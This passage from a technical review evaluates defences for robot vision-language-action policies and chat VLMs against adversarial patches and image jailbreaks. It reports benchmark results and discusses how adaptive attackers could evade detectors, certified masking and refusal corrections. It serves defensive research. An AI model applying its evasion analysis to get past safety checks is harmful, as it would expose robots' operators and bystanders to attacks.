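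The researchers could then introduce body-specific fine-tuning, a new camera position and a new action head one at a time, before moving on to a humanoid or mobile robot. Finally, they could print the patches and repeat the comparison on two real arms at the same table.

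## Defences before and at the projection layer

A defence can make attacked trials succeed more often and still be of little use, because it may also spoil normal trials, slow the robot down or stop only the attack its designers tried. Judging one takes four measurements:

- success on clean images with the defence switched on;
- success under attack, with and without the defence;
- the delay the defence adds to each movement;
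- success against an adaptive attack.

Suppose a policy succeeds in S_clean of its trials without an attack, S_att under attack, and S_def under attack with the defence. The share of the damage that the defence repairs is

(S_def − S_att) / (S_clean − S_att)

Delay matters because the robot constantly needs new movement commands. OpenVLA makes about six predictions a second, so a defence that adds ten predictions per image would leave almost two seconds between movements.

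Adaptive tests are easy to leave out, and the results on the other three measurements can look excellent without them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* that defences that clean up the image can give a false sense of security without adaptive tests.

### Compressing or blurring the image

The simplest defences alter the image before the model receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail and blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so either might destroy a pattern that depends on exact pixel values. Light compression stopped most of Li and colleagues' image jailbreaks on the chat model Qwen-VL.

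Patches survive much better. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind UADA) studied an attacker who sees only the start of a trial, builds one patch from those frames and leaves it in place. OpenVLA failed in 81.0% of attacked trials with no defence, 79.2% with JPEG compression and 80.2% with blur. If OpenVLA's usual success rate of 76.5% without an attack applies here, compression prevented about 3% of the failures the patch caused.

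The table has no row for compressed or blurred images without a patch, so it doesn't show whether a filter leaves the patch intact or weakens it but causes other failures. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that severe blur alone could reduce the success rate of another policy, VLA-Adapter, from about 96% to zero. In the patch study, blur lowered the failure rate on LIBERO-Object from 90.7% to 86.2% but raised it on LIBERO-Goal from 72.8% to 75.3%. Blur might have weakened the patch while causing failures of its own, although the rise on LIBERO-Goal is small enough to be chance.

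Either way, the robot still failed about four times in five. The attacker hadn't designed the patch to survive the filters, so these defences failed even without an adaptive attack.

Patches probably hold up better than the image jailbreak because coarse, high-contrast shapes can survive compression that removes a faint perturbation. Wang and colleagues also printed patches and showed them to a real arm through an ordinary camera. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. Compression might work better against faint perturbations such as ADVLA's, which this test didn't include.

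### What CertVLA certifies

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against any patch, however the attacker made it, provided that the changed pixels fit inside a square of known size in each camera's image. The patch may move between images. The guarantee doesn't cover a perturbation spread over the whole image, because everything outside the square must be unaltered.

The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so CertVLA uses a set of square masks at fixed positions. If the masks are M pixels wide and s pixels apart, any patch up to P pixels wide lies completely under at least one of them when

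P ≤ M − s + 1

Masks 75 pixels wide and 38 pixels apart, for example, are enough for a patch 38 pixels wide.

CertVLA places one mask on each new image and has the policy predict an action. It then adds a second mask and has the policy predict again, once for each position of the second mask. CertVLA accepts the one-mask action only if it is close to all the two-mask actions. Otherwise, it moves the first mask and starts again.

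This works because at least one of the second masks hides the patch completely, so the attacker cannot influence the policy's prediction from that image. If the patch had moved the one-mask action far from that prediction, CertVLA would reject the action.

The test for closeness, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

d_ij ≤ τ · Q_ij for every second mask j

Here d_ij is the average difference between the action with mask i and the action with masks i and j, as a share of the largest possible difference. Q_ij is the 95th percentile of the same difference in clean trials. Q_ij varies between pairs of masks because hiding the gripper should change an action more than hiding an empty corner. The tolerance τ is the same for all pairs.

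CertVLA therefore certifies that every executed action was close to one the policy would have chosen with the patch hidden, but not that the robot completes its task. To certify task completion, Lu and colleagues must also assume that a robot whose actions all stay within the tolerance will succeed. However, small errors can add up over a trial, as they seemed to in Pang and colleagues' tests.

The next table shows success under patch attacks, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. A certified success is a completed task in which every action passed the test.

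| Policy | Success with CertVLA | Certified success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, with extra training on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Pi-0 | 83.5% | 61.75% |
| Pi-0.5 | 90.75% | 76.5% |

These rates are high, but the table omits results for the same attacks without the defence, so the improvement is unknown. For pi-0 there may have been no improvement, since it succeeded in 86% of trials under a UPA-RFAS patch with no defence. The attacks in the two tests may differ, but pi-0 is a poor model for demonstrating a defence against patches that barely affect it.

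The certified rates are also surprisingly high given how Lu and colleagues set τ. They chose it so that at least half of clean trials should pass at every step, and with enough calibration trials the share should be close to half. Yet 94% of OpenVLA-OFT's attacked trials both passed and succeeded. There may have been too few calibration trials, or they may have differed from the test trials. The guarantee about the patch holds for any τ, but a looser tolerance makes it less informative.

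On a real Piper arm, pi-0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without an adversarial patch, four of ten with the patch, and six of ten with both the patch and CertVLA. Three of those six successes were certified. CertVLA recovered two of the five successes lost to the patch, but a difference of two trials in ten could easily be chance.

The main text reports neither the delay the defence adds nor the success rate on clean images with the defence on. The delay could be severe. In one configuration, which uses 64 masks, the algorithm needs 66 predictions for each image even if the first mask passes: one without masks, one with a single mask and 64 with two. If every mask fails at the last comparison, it needs 4,161 predictions. At OpenVLA's six predictions a second, 66 predictions would take 11 seconds. An operator with enough hardware could run many predictions in parallel, and a policy that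 outputs several movements at once would need to run the algorithm less often.

The masks also hide things the robot needs to see. A 75-pixel mask covers about 11% of a 224-pixel image, and the test uses two masks. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, larger masks and larger certified patches both lowered success, and OpenVLA-OFT was more sensitive to the masks than pi-0.

CertVLA is the strongest defence here against adaptive attacks, because its guarantee does not depend on how the attacker designs the pattern. But the guarantee only covers patches up to 38 pixels wide, and an attacker can use a bigger one. The patches in Wang and colleagues' 2024 study and in EDPA are 50 pixels wide. A wrist camera makes the limit easier to exceed, because the patch looks larger from close up.

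When no mask passes, CertVLA executes the most consistent action it found and marks it as uncertified. An operator could make the robot stop instead, which would be safer in many settings but would also let an attacker halt the robot with a sheet of paper.

### Adversarial training of the encoder

A defender can train the encoder to produce nearly the same features with and without the attack, instead of altering the image. The idea predates VLAs. To make CLIP robust, researchers repeatedly searched for the small perturbation that moved an image's features furthest, then trained the encoder to produce the original features for the perturbed image. Because the features of clean images changed little, developers could put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the language model.

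Xu and colleagues adapted this to patches on robot policies. If h gives the projected tokens of the original model and h* those of the model in training, the goal is to minimise

α|h*(x) − h(x)|² + (1 − α)|h*(x′) − h(x)|²

where x is a clean image and x′ is the same image with an EDPA patch. The first term preserves clean performance, and the other pulls the tokens of the attacked image towards those of the clean one. Xu and colleagues gave the two equal weight. They used every intermediate version of the patch, not only the finished one, and regularly restarted the patch from noise so that the encoder wouldn't just memorise one pattern.

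Because their "encoder" includes the projector, this training may have changed both. It left the language model alone.

The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Patch | Original encoder | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |

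Clean performance hardly changed, and the defence adds no delay because the model's size and structure are unchanged. The clearest improvement is against random noise, which no longer affects performance, apparently because the encoder has learned to ignore an irrelevant square in the picture. The defence is less effective against optimised patches, and the average hides large differences between suites. The failure rate under EDPA fell to 39.4% on LIBERO-Spatial but only to 91.2% on LIBERO-Long.

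Xu and colleagues point out that a patch sometimes covers an important object during training. The encoder then has to reproduce the features of the hidden object, which could, in principle, have the side effect of teaching it to guess them.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, later tested the same defence on OpenVLA-OFT, first with patches built on the undefended model and then with new ones optimised against the defended model. On LIBERO-Goal, the defended model's task success rate fell from 96.2% with the first patches to 85.4% with the new ones. On LIBERO-Long, it fell from 85.2% to 43.8%. The lower rates are still far above the undefended model's 22.2% and 10.0%, so the defence partly withstands this adaptive attack.

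An attacker who knows the defence can also do much more damage by switching to a different objective. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* introduces such an attack, Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD), which disrupts the model's features and also draws its attention to the patch. The paper's own defence, SARF, also trains only the encoder but adds a term to preserve the model's attention. The next table shows success rates for OpenVLA.

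| Suite | Encoder training | No patch | EDPA | AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | None | 79.2% | 0% | 0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | Xu and colleagues' method | 77.2% | 60.4% | 2.8% |
| LIBERO-Goal | SARF | 79.0% | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| LIBERO-Long | None | 53.8% | 0% | 0% |
| LIBERO-Long | Xu and colleagues' method | 51.0% | 27.6% | 1.0% |
| LIBERO-Long | SARF | 53.4% | 46.0% | 43.2% |

Training against EDPA gives almost no protection from AGSD, even when the attacker doesn't rebuild the AGSD patch for the defended model. SARF resists both attacks, but the same group designed SARF and AGSD, so a fairer test would use a patch with an objective that neither defence was designed to resist.

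The EDPA column also conflicts with the original results. Xu and colleagues' failure rates imply that their defended model succeeded in 26.1% of LIBERO-Goal trials and 8.8% of LIBERO-Long trials, compared with 60.4% and 27.6% in the EDPA column. This may be because they built their patches against the defended encoder, while the later test used patches built against the original encoder.

For SARF on a real PiPER arm, Zhang and colleagues report that average success under a printed AGSD patch rose from 23.0% to 65.0%.

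### Carrying a defence over to other tasks

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, and developers often fine-tune a separate policy for each set of tasks. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, by the same first author as the SARF paper, examines whether developers can train the defence once and reuse it.

The method treats a defence as a change in weights. If θᵢ are the encoder weights of a policy for task set i, and θᵢᴿ are the weights after adversarial training, the update is

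Δᵢ = θᵢᴿ − θᵢ

The defender adds this update to the encoder of another policy, which has had no adversarial training. The two encoders must have the same architecture and starting weights, since otherwise their weights wouldn't correspond to each other.

When several updates are available, averaging them weakens the result. The updates from LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object point in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.09, so averaging cancels much of each one. The two updates had an average length of 10.6, but the mean update had a length of only 7.8. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescale the mean update to a length of 10.6, multiplying it by about 1.35.

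They tested this on OpenVLA-OFT policies for the two remaining suites, with 500 trials for each number. The patches attacked both cameras.

| Suite | Defence | No patch | Patches for the original model | Patches rebuilt for the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | None | 97.2% | 22.2% | n/a |
| LIBERO-Goal | Update from LIBERO-Spatial | 93.0% | 87.2% | 72.6% |
| LIBERO-Goal | Plain mean of two updates | 94.6% | 76.6% | 61.4% |
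| LIBERO-Goal | Stretched mean | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| LIBERO-Long | None | 93.2% | 10.0% | n/a |
| LIBERO-Long | Update from LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | Plain mean of two updates | 90.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | Stretched mean | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

A single borrowed update restores most of the performance lost to the original patches. The stretched mean does about as well as adversarial training on the target suite itself, at least in this test. But stretching it further, to twice the mean, cut clean success on LIBERO-Long to 76.8%, lower than for any method in the table.

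The borrowed updates have the same weaknesses as the training that produced them. On OpenVLA, updates from EDPA training left the success rate under AGSD at 2.0% on LIBERO-Goal and 0.8% on LIBERO-Long. With updates from SARF, the rates were 71.8% and 43.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with pi-0 on a real PiPER arm, using printed EDPA patches and four tasks with 100 trials per condition. Average success was 68.0% without a patch and 20.3% with one. Combining updates from two other tasks and scaling them up raised success with the patch to 45.8%, recovering about 53% of the loss. Adversarial training on each task itself reached 48.5%.

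A single borrowed update repaired most of the damage in simulation but reached only 27.5% on the real arm. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it may be because the simulated suites, which use the same arm, cameras and style of image, have more in common than real tasks do.

The real-arm results also leave out two of the four measurements. They report clean success only for the undefended policy, and the defence could have lowered it. In simulation, the defence lowered pi-0's clean success on LIBERO-Long from 81.0% to 75.8%. The adaptive results come only from simulation. The method adds no delay and needs no attacked images of the new task, but it still requires adversarial training on the source tasks. The tests transfer defences only between tasks on the same kind of arm.

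### Training a model to refuse under attack

Adversarial training can also target a model's answers. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (Weng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) aims to make VLMs keep refusing harmful requests when the image is adversarial. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers while keeping it close to a fixed reference model.

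Their version, ADPO, minimises

−log σ( β log [f(y₊ | x + δ) / g(y₊ | x)] − β log [f(y₋ | x + δ) / g(y₋ | x)] )

Here f is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and g is the same probability for the reference model. The preferred answer y₊ is a refusal, and the rejected answer y₋ is harmful. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the model follows the reference. Before each training step, the trainer searches for the perturbation δ that makes the harmful answer most likely. The reference model has also had adversarial training.

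The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5. For the two attacks, lower is better, while for the two tests of ordinary ability, higher is better.

| Test | No safety training | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO | ADPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues' universal image | 64.5% | 19.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% |
| A separate image for each request | 84.0% | 76.0% | 33.0% | 0.5% |
| MM-Vet score | 29.9 | 28.6 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
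| LLaVABench score | 59.5 | 53.6 | 54.4 | 48.2 |

ADPO nearly eliminates both attacks, but it also lowers both ability scores by about 19%. Weng and colleagues call this a slight trade-off, which seems to understate the loss. They also acknowledge that they used only one method to generate perturbations during training. The attacks in the table rely on similar gradient steps, so the results are weaker evidence of how ADPO would perform against an attacker who uses a different method.

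One variant perturbs the model's internal state instead of the image. In the experiments, the perturbations went into layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of the language model, well past the projector, although the paper describes their location as the latent space of the image and text embeddings, which sounds like the projector's output. This variant did about as well as the one with perturbed images, allowing 2.0% of the separate-image attacks to succeed. Because the perturbations enter so late, this result doesn't show what training on perturbed projected tokens would achieve.

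The ADPO tests cover only chat models. Applying ADPO to a policy such as OpenVLA would require pairs of movements instead of pairs of answers. The retreats from *HazardArena* could perhaps serve as the refusals.

### Adding or replacing a projector

A developer could also leave the encoder unchanged and modify its connection to the language model. Liu, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models*, added a second projector to LLaVA-1.5. It turns the same image features the original projector receives into extra tokens that carry information about risk. They also added trainable "safety tokens" and a classifier that estimates the type and severity of harmful content. They trained these additions with the rest of the model frozen, then trained the language model to use the new information.

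On a benchmark that GPT-4 scored, the average rose from 6.39 to 8.26, compared with 7.92 for GPT-4V. This score reflects all the additions and the retrained language model, so it can't be credited to the projector alone.

The design is also better suited to openly harmful pictures than to adversarial ones. The original projector works as before, and the new one only adds a warning. Both depend on the same encoder, so an attacker who corrupts its features may also suppress the warning. The model is a chat model, and the reported scores don't cover robot policies or attacks built against the new projector.

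*StableVLA* does change the projector of a robot policy. It starts from VLA-Adapter, a small policy with half a billion parameters, and replaces the projector with one based on the information bottleneck principle. According to this principle, a layer should keep what it needs for the task and discard everything else. In symbols, it should minimise

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; S)

where X is the encoder's output, Z the projector's output and S the information needed to choose an action. I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and β sets the balance.

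The new projector measures how strongly each pair of feature channels varies together across the image and turns each result into a gate between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues expect noise to vary independently of meaningful features and so to receive a gate near zero. But their formula gives two unrelated channels a gate of 0.5, so the noise would be weaker but still present. They also keep an ordinary MLP alongside the gated path, because filtering alone removes fine detail that the robot needs for precise movements.

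Under the most severe image corruption, such as noise and blur, StableVLA averaged 67.4% success over the four LIBERO suites, compared with 40.3% for VLA-Adapter. On clean images, the two were almost equal, at 96.7% and 96.2%. On a real robot packing a doll under corrupted images, StableVLA succeeded in 50% of trials, VLA-Adapter in 20% and the much larger pi-0.5 in 40%. StableVLA's change adds fewer than ten million parameters, so it probably adds little delay.

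This is the best evidence so far that the choice of projector affects a robot's robustness, since Fu and colleagues kept the other training settings the same. But the evidence covers ordinary corruption, not optimised attacks. The design might even help an attacker, because the new gates, unlike a plain MLP, depend on the whole image. A patch in one corner could therefore change how the projector treats every other square. A perturbation can also bypass the filter through the MLP path.

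No published defence seems to have regularised or replaced a robot policy's projector and then been tested against images optimised through the new projector. EDPA's defence comes closest, if its training included the projector. StableVLA and VLA-Adapter would be a good pair for such a test, with one patch optimised through each projector.

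## Defences where vision, language and robot state are combined

A defence at the vision encoder or projector can use only the image. Once the model combines the image with the instruction and the robot's state, a defender can use three more kinds of information. Attention weights show which parts of the image the words and action tokens draw on, so a patch of background that receives much of the attention is suspicious. The language model's hidden states, its internal vectors at each layer, can differ systematically between safe and unsafe inputs. The joint sensors show where the arm is without using the camera.

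A patch can't change the robot's joint readings, so they are a useful reference for defences. Pang and colleagues point out that an attacker who works only from a public ancestor model never queries the victim model, so monitoring queries won't reveal the attack. They conclude that detection has to rely on the inputs or on the robot itself.

A defence can combine vision, language and robot state even when the policy doesn't take all three as input. OpenVLA has no robot-state input, for example, but separate software can read the robot's joint positions and compare them with the camera image.

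### Removing what attracts attention

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, defend a policy without retraining it or adding another model. Every 20 control steps, RECLAIM searches for a suspicious region and decides how to edit it:

1. It measures how much attention each image square receives from the vision encoder's summary token. Squares that attract steady attention over time score highest.
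2. It uses the joint readings and camera calibration to work out which squares the arm and gripper cover, and lowers their scores, since a policy has good reason to attend to its own arm. A fully covered square keeps about 37% of its score.
3. It picks up to five high-scoring regions and tries nine edits on each, such as greying it out, blurring it or filling it in from the surrounding pixels.
4. It runs the policy on the edited images and applies the best edit, or leaves the image unchanged if none qualifies.
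5. It keeps that edit until the next search, unless the arm moves into the region or the predicted action becomes invalid. Earlier edits stay in memory and compete with new ones.

To rank the edits, RECLAIM calculates

(m₀ − m)/m₀ + 0.3 · ΔH/(s + |ΔH|)

Here m₀ and m are the region's shares of attention before and after the edit, ΔH is the drop in the policy's uncertainty about its next action, and s is a scale set on normal images. If an edit reduces a region's share from 40% to 8%, the first term is 0.8. The other term can add or subtract at most 0.3. An edit qualifies only if a different kind of edit to the same region leaves attention elsewhere about the same.

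The table shows OpenVLA's success rates with and without RECLAIM. The grey square and the shuffled patch are unoptimised controls. The shuffled patch has the same pixels as the UADA patch, in random order. Each suite had 20 trials without a patch and 60 in each of the other conditions.

| Image | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 85% → 85% | 80% → 85% | 60% → 70% | 50% → 30% | 68.8% → 67.5% |
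| Grey square | 80% → 58% | 77% → 73% | 62% → 77% | 53% → 28% | 67.9% → 59.2% |
| Shuffled patch | 70% → 63% | 83% → 87% | 82% → 77% | 43% → 18% | 69.6% → 61.3% |
| UADA patch | 0% → 38% | 0% → 70% | 0% → 65% | 0% → 38% | 0% → 52.9% |

RECLAIM recovered about 77% of the success rate lost to UADA. It did similarly well against EDPA and UPA-RFAS, but recovered only 49% of the loss under UPA. On another policy, NORA, it raised success under UADA from 37.1% to 40.1%, recovering about an eighth of the loss.

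RECLAIM lowers success on clean images by only about one point on average, but on LIBERO-Long success fell by 20 points without a patch and by 25 with either control. With RECLAIM on, the robot did better on this suite under the UADA attack than on clean images. RECLAIM apparently edits things the robot needs when there is no attack to remove. In the grey-square trials, its edits overlapped the square by less than 1%, so they mostly changed other parts of the scene.

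RECLAIM raises the mean time per control step from 265 to 549 milliseconds, but this average is also misleading because ordinary steps take about as long as before, while each full search takes 5.9 seconds. A simulator can pause until the search finishes, but a real arm would spend about half its time waiting unless it kept moving on an old decision.

The joint readings contribute surprisingly little. Removing the geometric discount from the second step lowered success under UADA from 52.9% to 50.4%, a difference of six trials in 240. Removing the memory instead cut success to 4.2%. Zhu and colleagues kept each patch at a fixed position in the image throughout a trial, which probably makes an old edit easier to reuse. A patch on a moving object, or one seen by a wrist camera, would test the memory better.

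Zhu and colleagues generated their patches in advance and report no attack designed to defeat RECLAIM. An attacker who knew the procedure could try to change the robot's actions without attracting steady attention. They could also try to steer RECLAIM's edits onto an object the robot needs, so that the defence causes the failure.

### Comparing the camera with the joints

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* also uses joint readings, but gives them a more central role. Proprioception is the robot's sense of its own position. The researchers first examined which visual tokens an attack disturbs by comparing the vision encoder's output at each place in the image with and without a patch.

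UADA and UPA-RFAS add robot-like features at the patch, while VLA-Hijack weakens the real arm's features and disturbs tokens across most of the image. At least in the examples the researchers show, the robot's position in the visual features no longer matches its joint readings under any of the three attacks.

To detect the mismatch, the defence first works out where the arm should appear in the camera image. It calculates the positions of the wrist, palm and gripper from the joint readings, then projects their three-dimensional shapes onto the image. Any image square that contains part of these shapes belongs to the expected robot region.

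It then estimates where the vision encoder's features place the robot. From 1,000 clean frames per LIBERO suite, the researchers calculated the mean and spread of robot tokens and of background tokens. Each new token receives a score for how much better it fits the robot group than the background group, and the defence converts these scores into weights πₖ that add up to 1. The mismatch is

D = √(Σₖ πₖdₖ²)

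where dₖ is the distance from square k to the nearest square in the expected region. If all the weight is on the real arm, D is zero. If a patch eight squares away takes 5% of the weight, D is √(0.05 × 64), or about 1.8 squares. At 50%, it is about 5.7.

When D exceeds a threshold, the defence uses the gradient of D to find the pixels that contribute most to the mismatch. It then blocks attention to the most suspicious tokens outside the expected robot region, one at a time, until D falls below the threshold or the number of blocked tokens reaches a limit.

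The next table shows average success over the four LIBERO suites, with 100 trials per suite. The last row gives results with a second, ordinary-looking robot arm in the scene.

| Attack | OpenVLA, undefended | OpenVLA, defended | Pi-0, undefended | Pi-0, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| UADA | 0% | 64.3% | n/a | n/a |
| VLA-Hijack | 2.0% | 62.3% | 21.3% | 89.3% |
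| UPA-RFAS | 0% | 63.0% | 76.3% | 91.5% |
| EDPA | 0.3% | 62.0% | 81.5% | 92.3% |
| Second arm | 4.0% | 60.3% | 45.3% | 83.0% |

The defence worked well and hardly reduced performance on clean inputs. On the real WidowX AI arm, it detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials and raised the number of successes from 5 to 16, compared with 19 without an attack.

Detection doesn't always require joint readings, which help most when the false robot in an attack looks like a real one. An older detector, which only checks how far an image's features lie from those of normal images, scored at least 0.94 on every patch attack. The score measures how well a detector separates attacked frames from clean ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the attack was a second arm, the older detector scored only 0.78 on OpenVLA, compared with 0.97 for the consistency check.

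The check needs accurate camera calibration. In a simulated test with OpenVLA, it separated normal views from views rotated by five degrees with a score of 0.95. If someone has knocked the camera, an alarm is useful, but blocking image tokens is the wrong response. The researchers call the method lightweight but give no timings. Comparing the positions is probably quick, but finding and blocking a patch takes longer because it requires 16 noisy copies of the image and another pass through the vision encoder after each blocked token.

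Unlike Zhu and colleagues, these researchers tested adaptive attacks. One required the UADA patch to preserve the robot's features, and the other required it to keep D low. In both attacks, a patch under a weak constraint still disrupted the robot but was easy to detect. Strengthening the constraint made the patch harder to detect but left it little more harmful than random noise.

This is good evidence that the most obvious way to evade the check does not work, but it covers only one base attack, on OpenVLA in LIBERO-Spatial. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could instead disturb how the model perceives an object, without changing the robot's features. If the robot mistakes a bowl for background, its arm position still matches the joint readings. The attacker would probably need to know the task, so such a patch might transfer less well.

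A patch on the robot might also avoid detection, because robot-like features inside the expected region add nothing to D and the defence never blocks tokens there. The reported placement tests don't cover this case, since they start one token away from that region. If an attacker can falsify the joint readings, the comparison has no reliable reference.

### Reading an attack from the hidden state

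In 2024, Huang and colleagues tried to detect adversarial images for VLMs using a single vector. They recorded the language model's last hidden state for pairs of attacked and clean inputs, and averaged the differences:

a = average of (h_attacked − h_clean)

A new input counts as adversarial if its hidden state lies farther along the direction a than the average for all the training examples, both clean and attacked.

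Across three test sets, the detector's accuracy averaged 83.1% on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4. A check took only 0.14 seconds on LLaVA because the model didn't have to generate an answer. But the detector missed 57% of the attacks in one of LLaVA's test sets. Huang and colleagues point out that a lower threshold would have caught 87.6% of them, but they could only choose that value after seeing the results.

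The method also needs known attacks to learn from, and the training and test images came from the same kind of optimisation. The main text includes no test against an attacker who knows the vector. Such an attacker could add the position along that vector to the objective and search for an image that causes harm while staying below the threshold.

Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, apply a similar idea to two robot policies, pi-0.5 and SmolVLA. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. By switching a UADA patch on and off, they found a feature that rises when the patch is present. A separate linear probe then decides when to suppress that feature:

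h′ = h − gλzd

Here z is the feature's strength and d is its direction. The factor g is 1 when the probe detects a patch and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how strongly to suppress the feature.

The probe detected 82% to 85% of the attacked steps and gave false alarms on less than 1% of clean ones, but suppressing the feature helped little. The patch appeared only three or ten times per trial. With ten appearances, pi-0.5's success rate rose from 26.0% to 32.4%. The gains in the other three conditions were smaller than their standard errors. Knowing exactly when the patch was present didn't help much more, so the weakness seems to be in the correction rather than the detection.

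The next table shows success rates under UADA without and with each of the three robot defences. Each row comes from a different test, and Horiba and colleagues used only LIBERO-Long, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence | Policy | No patch | UADA patch | Damage repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECLAIM | OpenVLA | 68.8% → 67.5% | 0% → 52.9% | 77% |
| Consistency check | OpenVLA | 68.0% → 68.0% | 0% → 64.3% | 94% |
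| Feature suppression | Pi-0.5 | 54.4% → 54.6% | 26.0% → 32.4% | 23% |
| Feature suppression | SmolVLA | 41.4% → 36.6% | 6.2% → 7.6% | 4% |

Suppressing the feature all the time, without the probe, cut pi-0.5's success rate on clean inputs from 54.4% to 35.2%, so the feature evidently overlaps with information the robot uses when there is no attack. Horiba and colleagues tested only UADA and leave unseen attacks to future work. They don't report an adaptive attack, which would have to disturb the robot without triggering the probe or using the suppressed feature.

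The tests also show that pi-0.5 is vulnerable to some patches. Patches built on its public predecessor barely affected it, but one built on pi-0.5 itself halved its success rate after appearing only ten times in a trial.

### Subtracting the shift an image causes

Other corrections try to restore refusals that a VLM loses when it receives an image. Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM) is the method Liu and colleagues used to undo the shift that a blank image causes:

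h_corrected = h(x, image) − α[h(x, blank) − h(x)]

Here x is the written request and α sets the strength of the correction. The sign here is the intended one, but one of the paper's later formulas has the opposite sign, which would increase the shift instead of removing it.

One version of CMRM calculates a separate shift for each request, and the other uses a single direction taken from many examples. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, separate shifts reduced unsafe answers to 3.15%, compared with 5.41% for the single direction. Separate shifts also lowered scores on two tests of ordinary ability by about two points each. The correction works best when applied to every layer. At α = 2, the correction pushed the hidden states too far and the model malfunctioned.

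Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, remove less. They argue that only part of the shift makes a request look safer, while the rest carries what the model needs to know about the image. Their method, ShiftDC, replaces the image with a caption to get a text-only reference state. If m is the shift from that reference to the state with the image, the corrected state is

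h_corrected = h(x, image) − [(m · s)/|s|²]s

The vector s points from the average state for unsafe written requests to the average for safe ones.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the horizontal coordinate shows how safe a request looks to the model, with negative values meaning unsafe, and the vertical coordinate holds information about the image. A harmful request with a caption has the state (−2, 1), and replacing the caption with the image moves it to (1, 4). The shift m is therefore (3, 3), and the request now looks safe.

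If s is (4, 0), ShiftDC subtracts only the horizontal part, (3, 0). The result is (−2, 4), which looks unsafe again but keeps all the information about the image. If a blank image shifts the state by (2.5, 1), CMRM at α = 1 gives (−1.5, 3). This also looks unsafe but loses some of the vertical part. At α = 2, the result is (−4, 2), well past the original text state.

Zou and colleagues found some evidence that this safety direction matters. The cosine similarity between m and s was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. On a test that hides harmful requests in pictures of text, ShiftDC cut LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful answers from 62.4% to 8.5%. The model's score on MM-Vet, a test of ordinary ability, fell only from 30.5 to 30.4.

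Both methods can restore only the language model's existing tendency to refuse. On another benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 failed to refuse 49.2% of text-only requests. With pictures of text, ShiftDC lowered the failure rate from 69.3% to 39.7%, which is still high. The test counts any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, so these figures may overstate the rate of harmful answers.

Neither paper's main text reports an attack designed with knowledge of the correction. CMRM's correction doesn't depend on the attacker's image, so a white-box attacker can still compute gradients through the corrected model and search for an image that causes a larger shift. ShiftDC is harder to overcome this way because it measures the shift for each input. But its reference caption comes from a model that has seen the same image, so an adversarial image might distort the caption. The image might also weaken refusal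 through a direction other than s.

### Corrections for a policy that never refuses

CMRM restores refusal by returning the hidden state to a region where a chat model has learned to decline. A policy like pi-0.5, which completed over 95% of tasks with harmful reasons attached, has little refusal to restore. Robot training doesn't teach the policy to decline, and moving its hidden state doesn't add that response.

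The text-only reference is also a problem because a robot policy, unlike a chat model, can't sensibly choose a movement without an image of the scene. Its training data always included images, so subtracting the shift an image causes could move the policy away from the states it was trained on. ShiftDC also needs a new caption whenever the image changes, which would be slow for a robot that acts several times a second.

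Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, correct the model's hidden state instead of relying on refusal. They find directions in it for concepts such as "bowl", "gasoline" and "toxic", and have a language model rate how dangerous each concept is. When the combined strength of the dangerous concepts exceeds a threshold, the defence weakens the strongest of them and leaves the rest of the state intact. Wen and colleagues report that this cut attack success by more than 70% while maintaining performance on ordinary tasks.

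It is unclear what movement a robot should make when the method weakens the concept of gasoline. The robot might stop, pick up another object or put the can on the stove anyway. Danger also depends on how concepts combine. For example, one of the sentences Wen and colleagues used to find the gasoline direction is about moving a can away from a heater, which is what a safe robot should do. The method probably would not stop a patch that only makes the robot drop a carrot, because that failure need not involve a dangerous concept.

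In chat, *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) adds a refusal direction to a VLM's hidden states to make it decline more often, or subtracts it to make it decline less often. To apply this to a robot, a defender would first have to train the policy to decline, for example with the retreats in *HazardArena*, and then check that a direction in its hidden states controls that movement.

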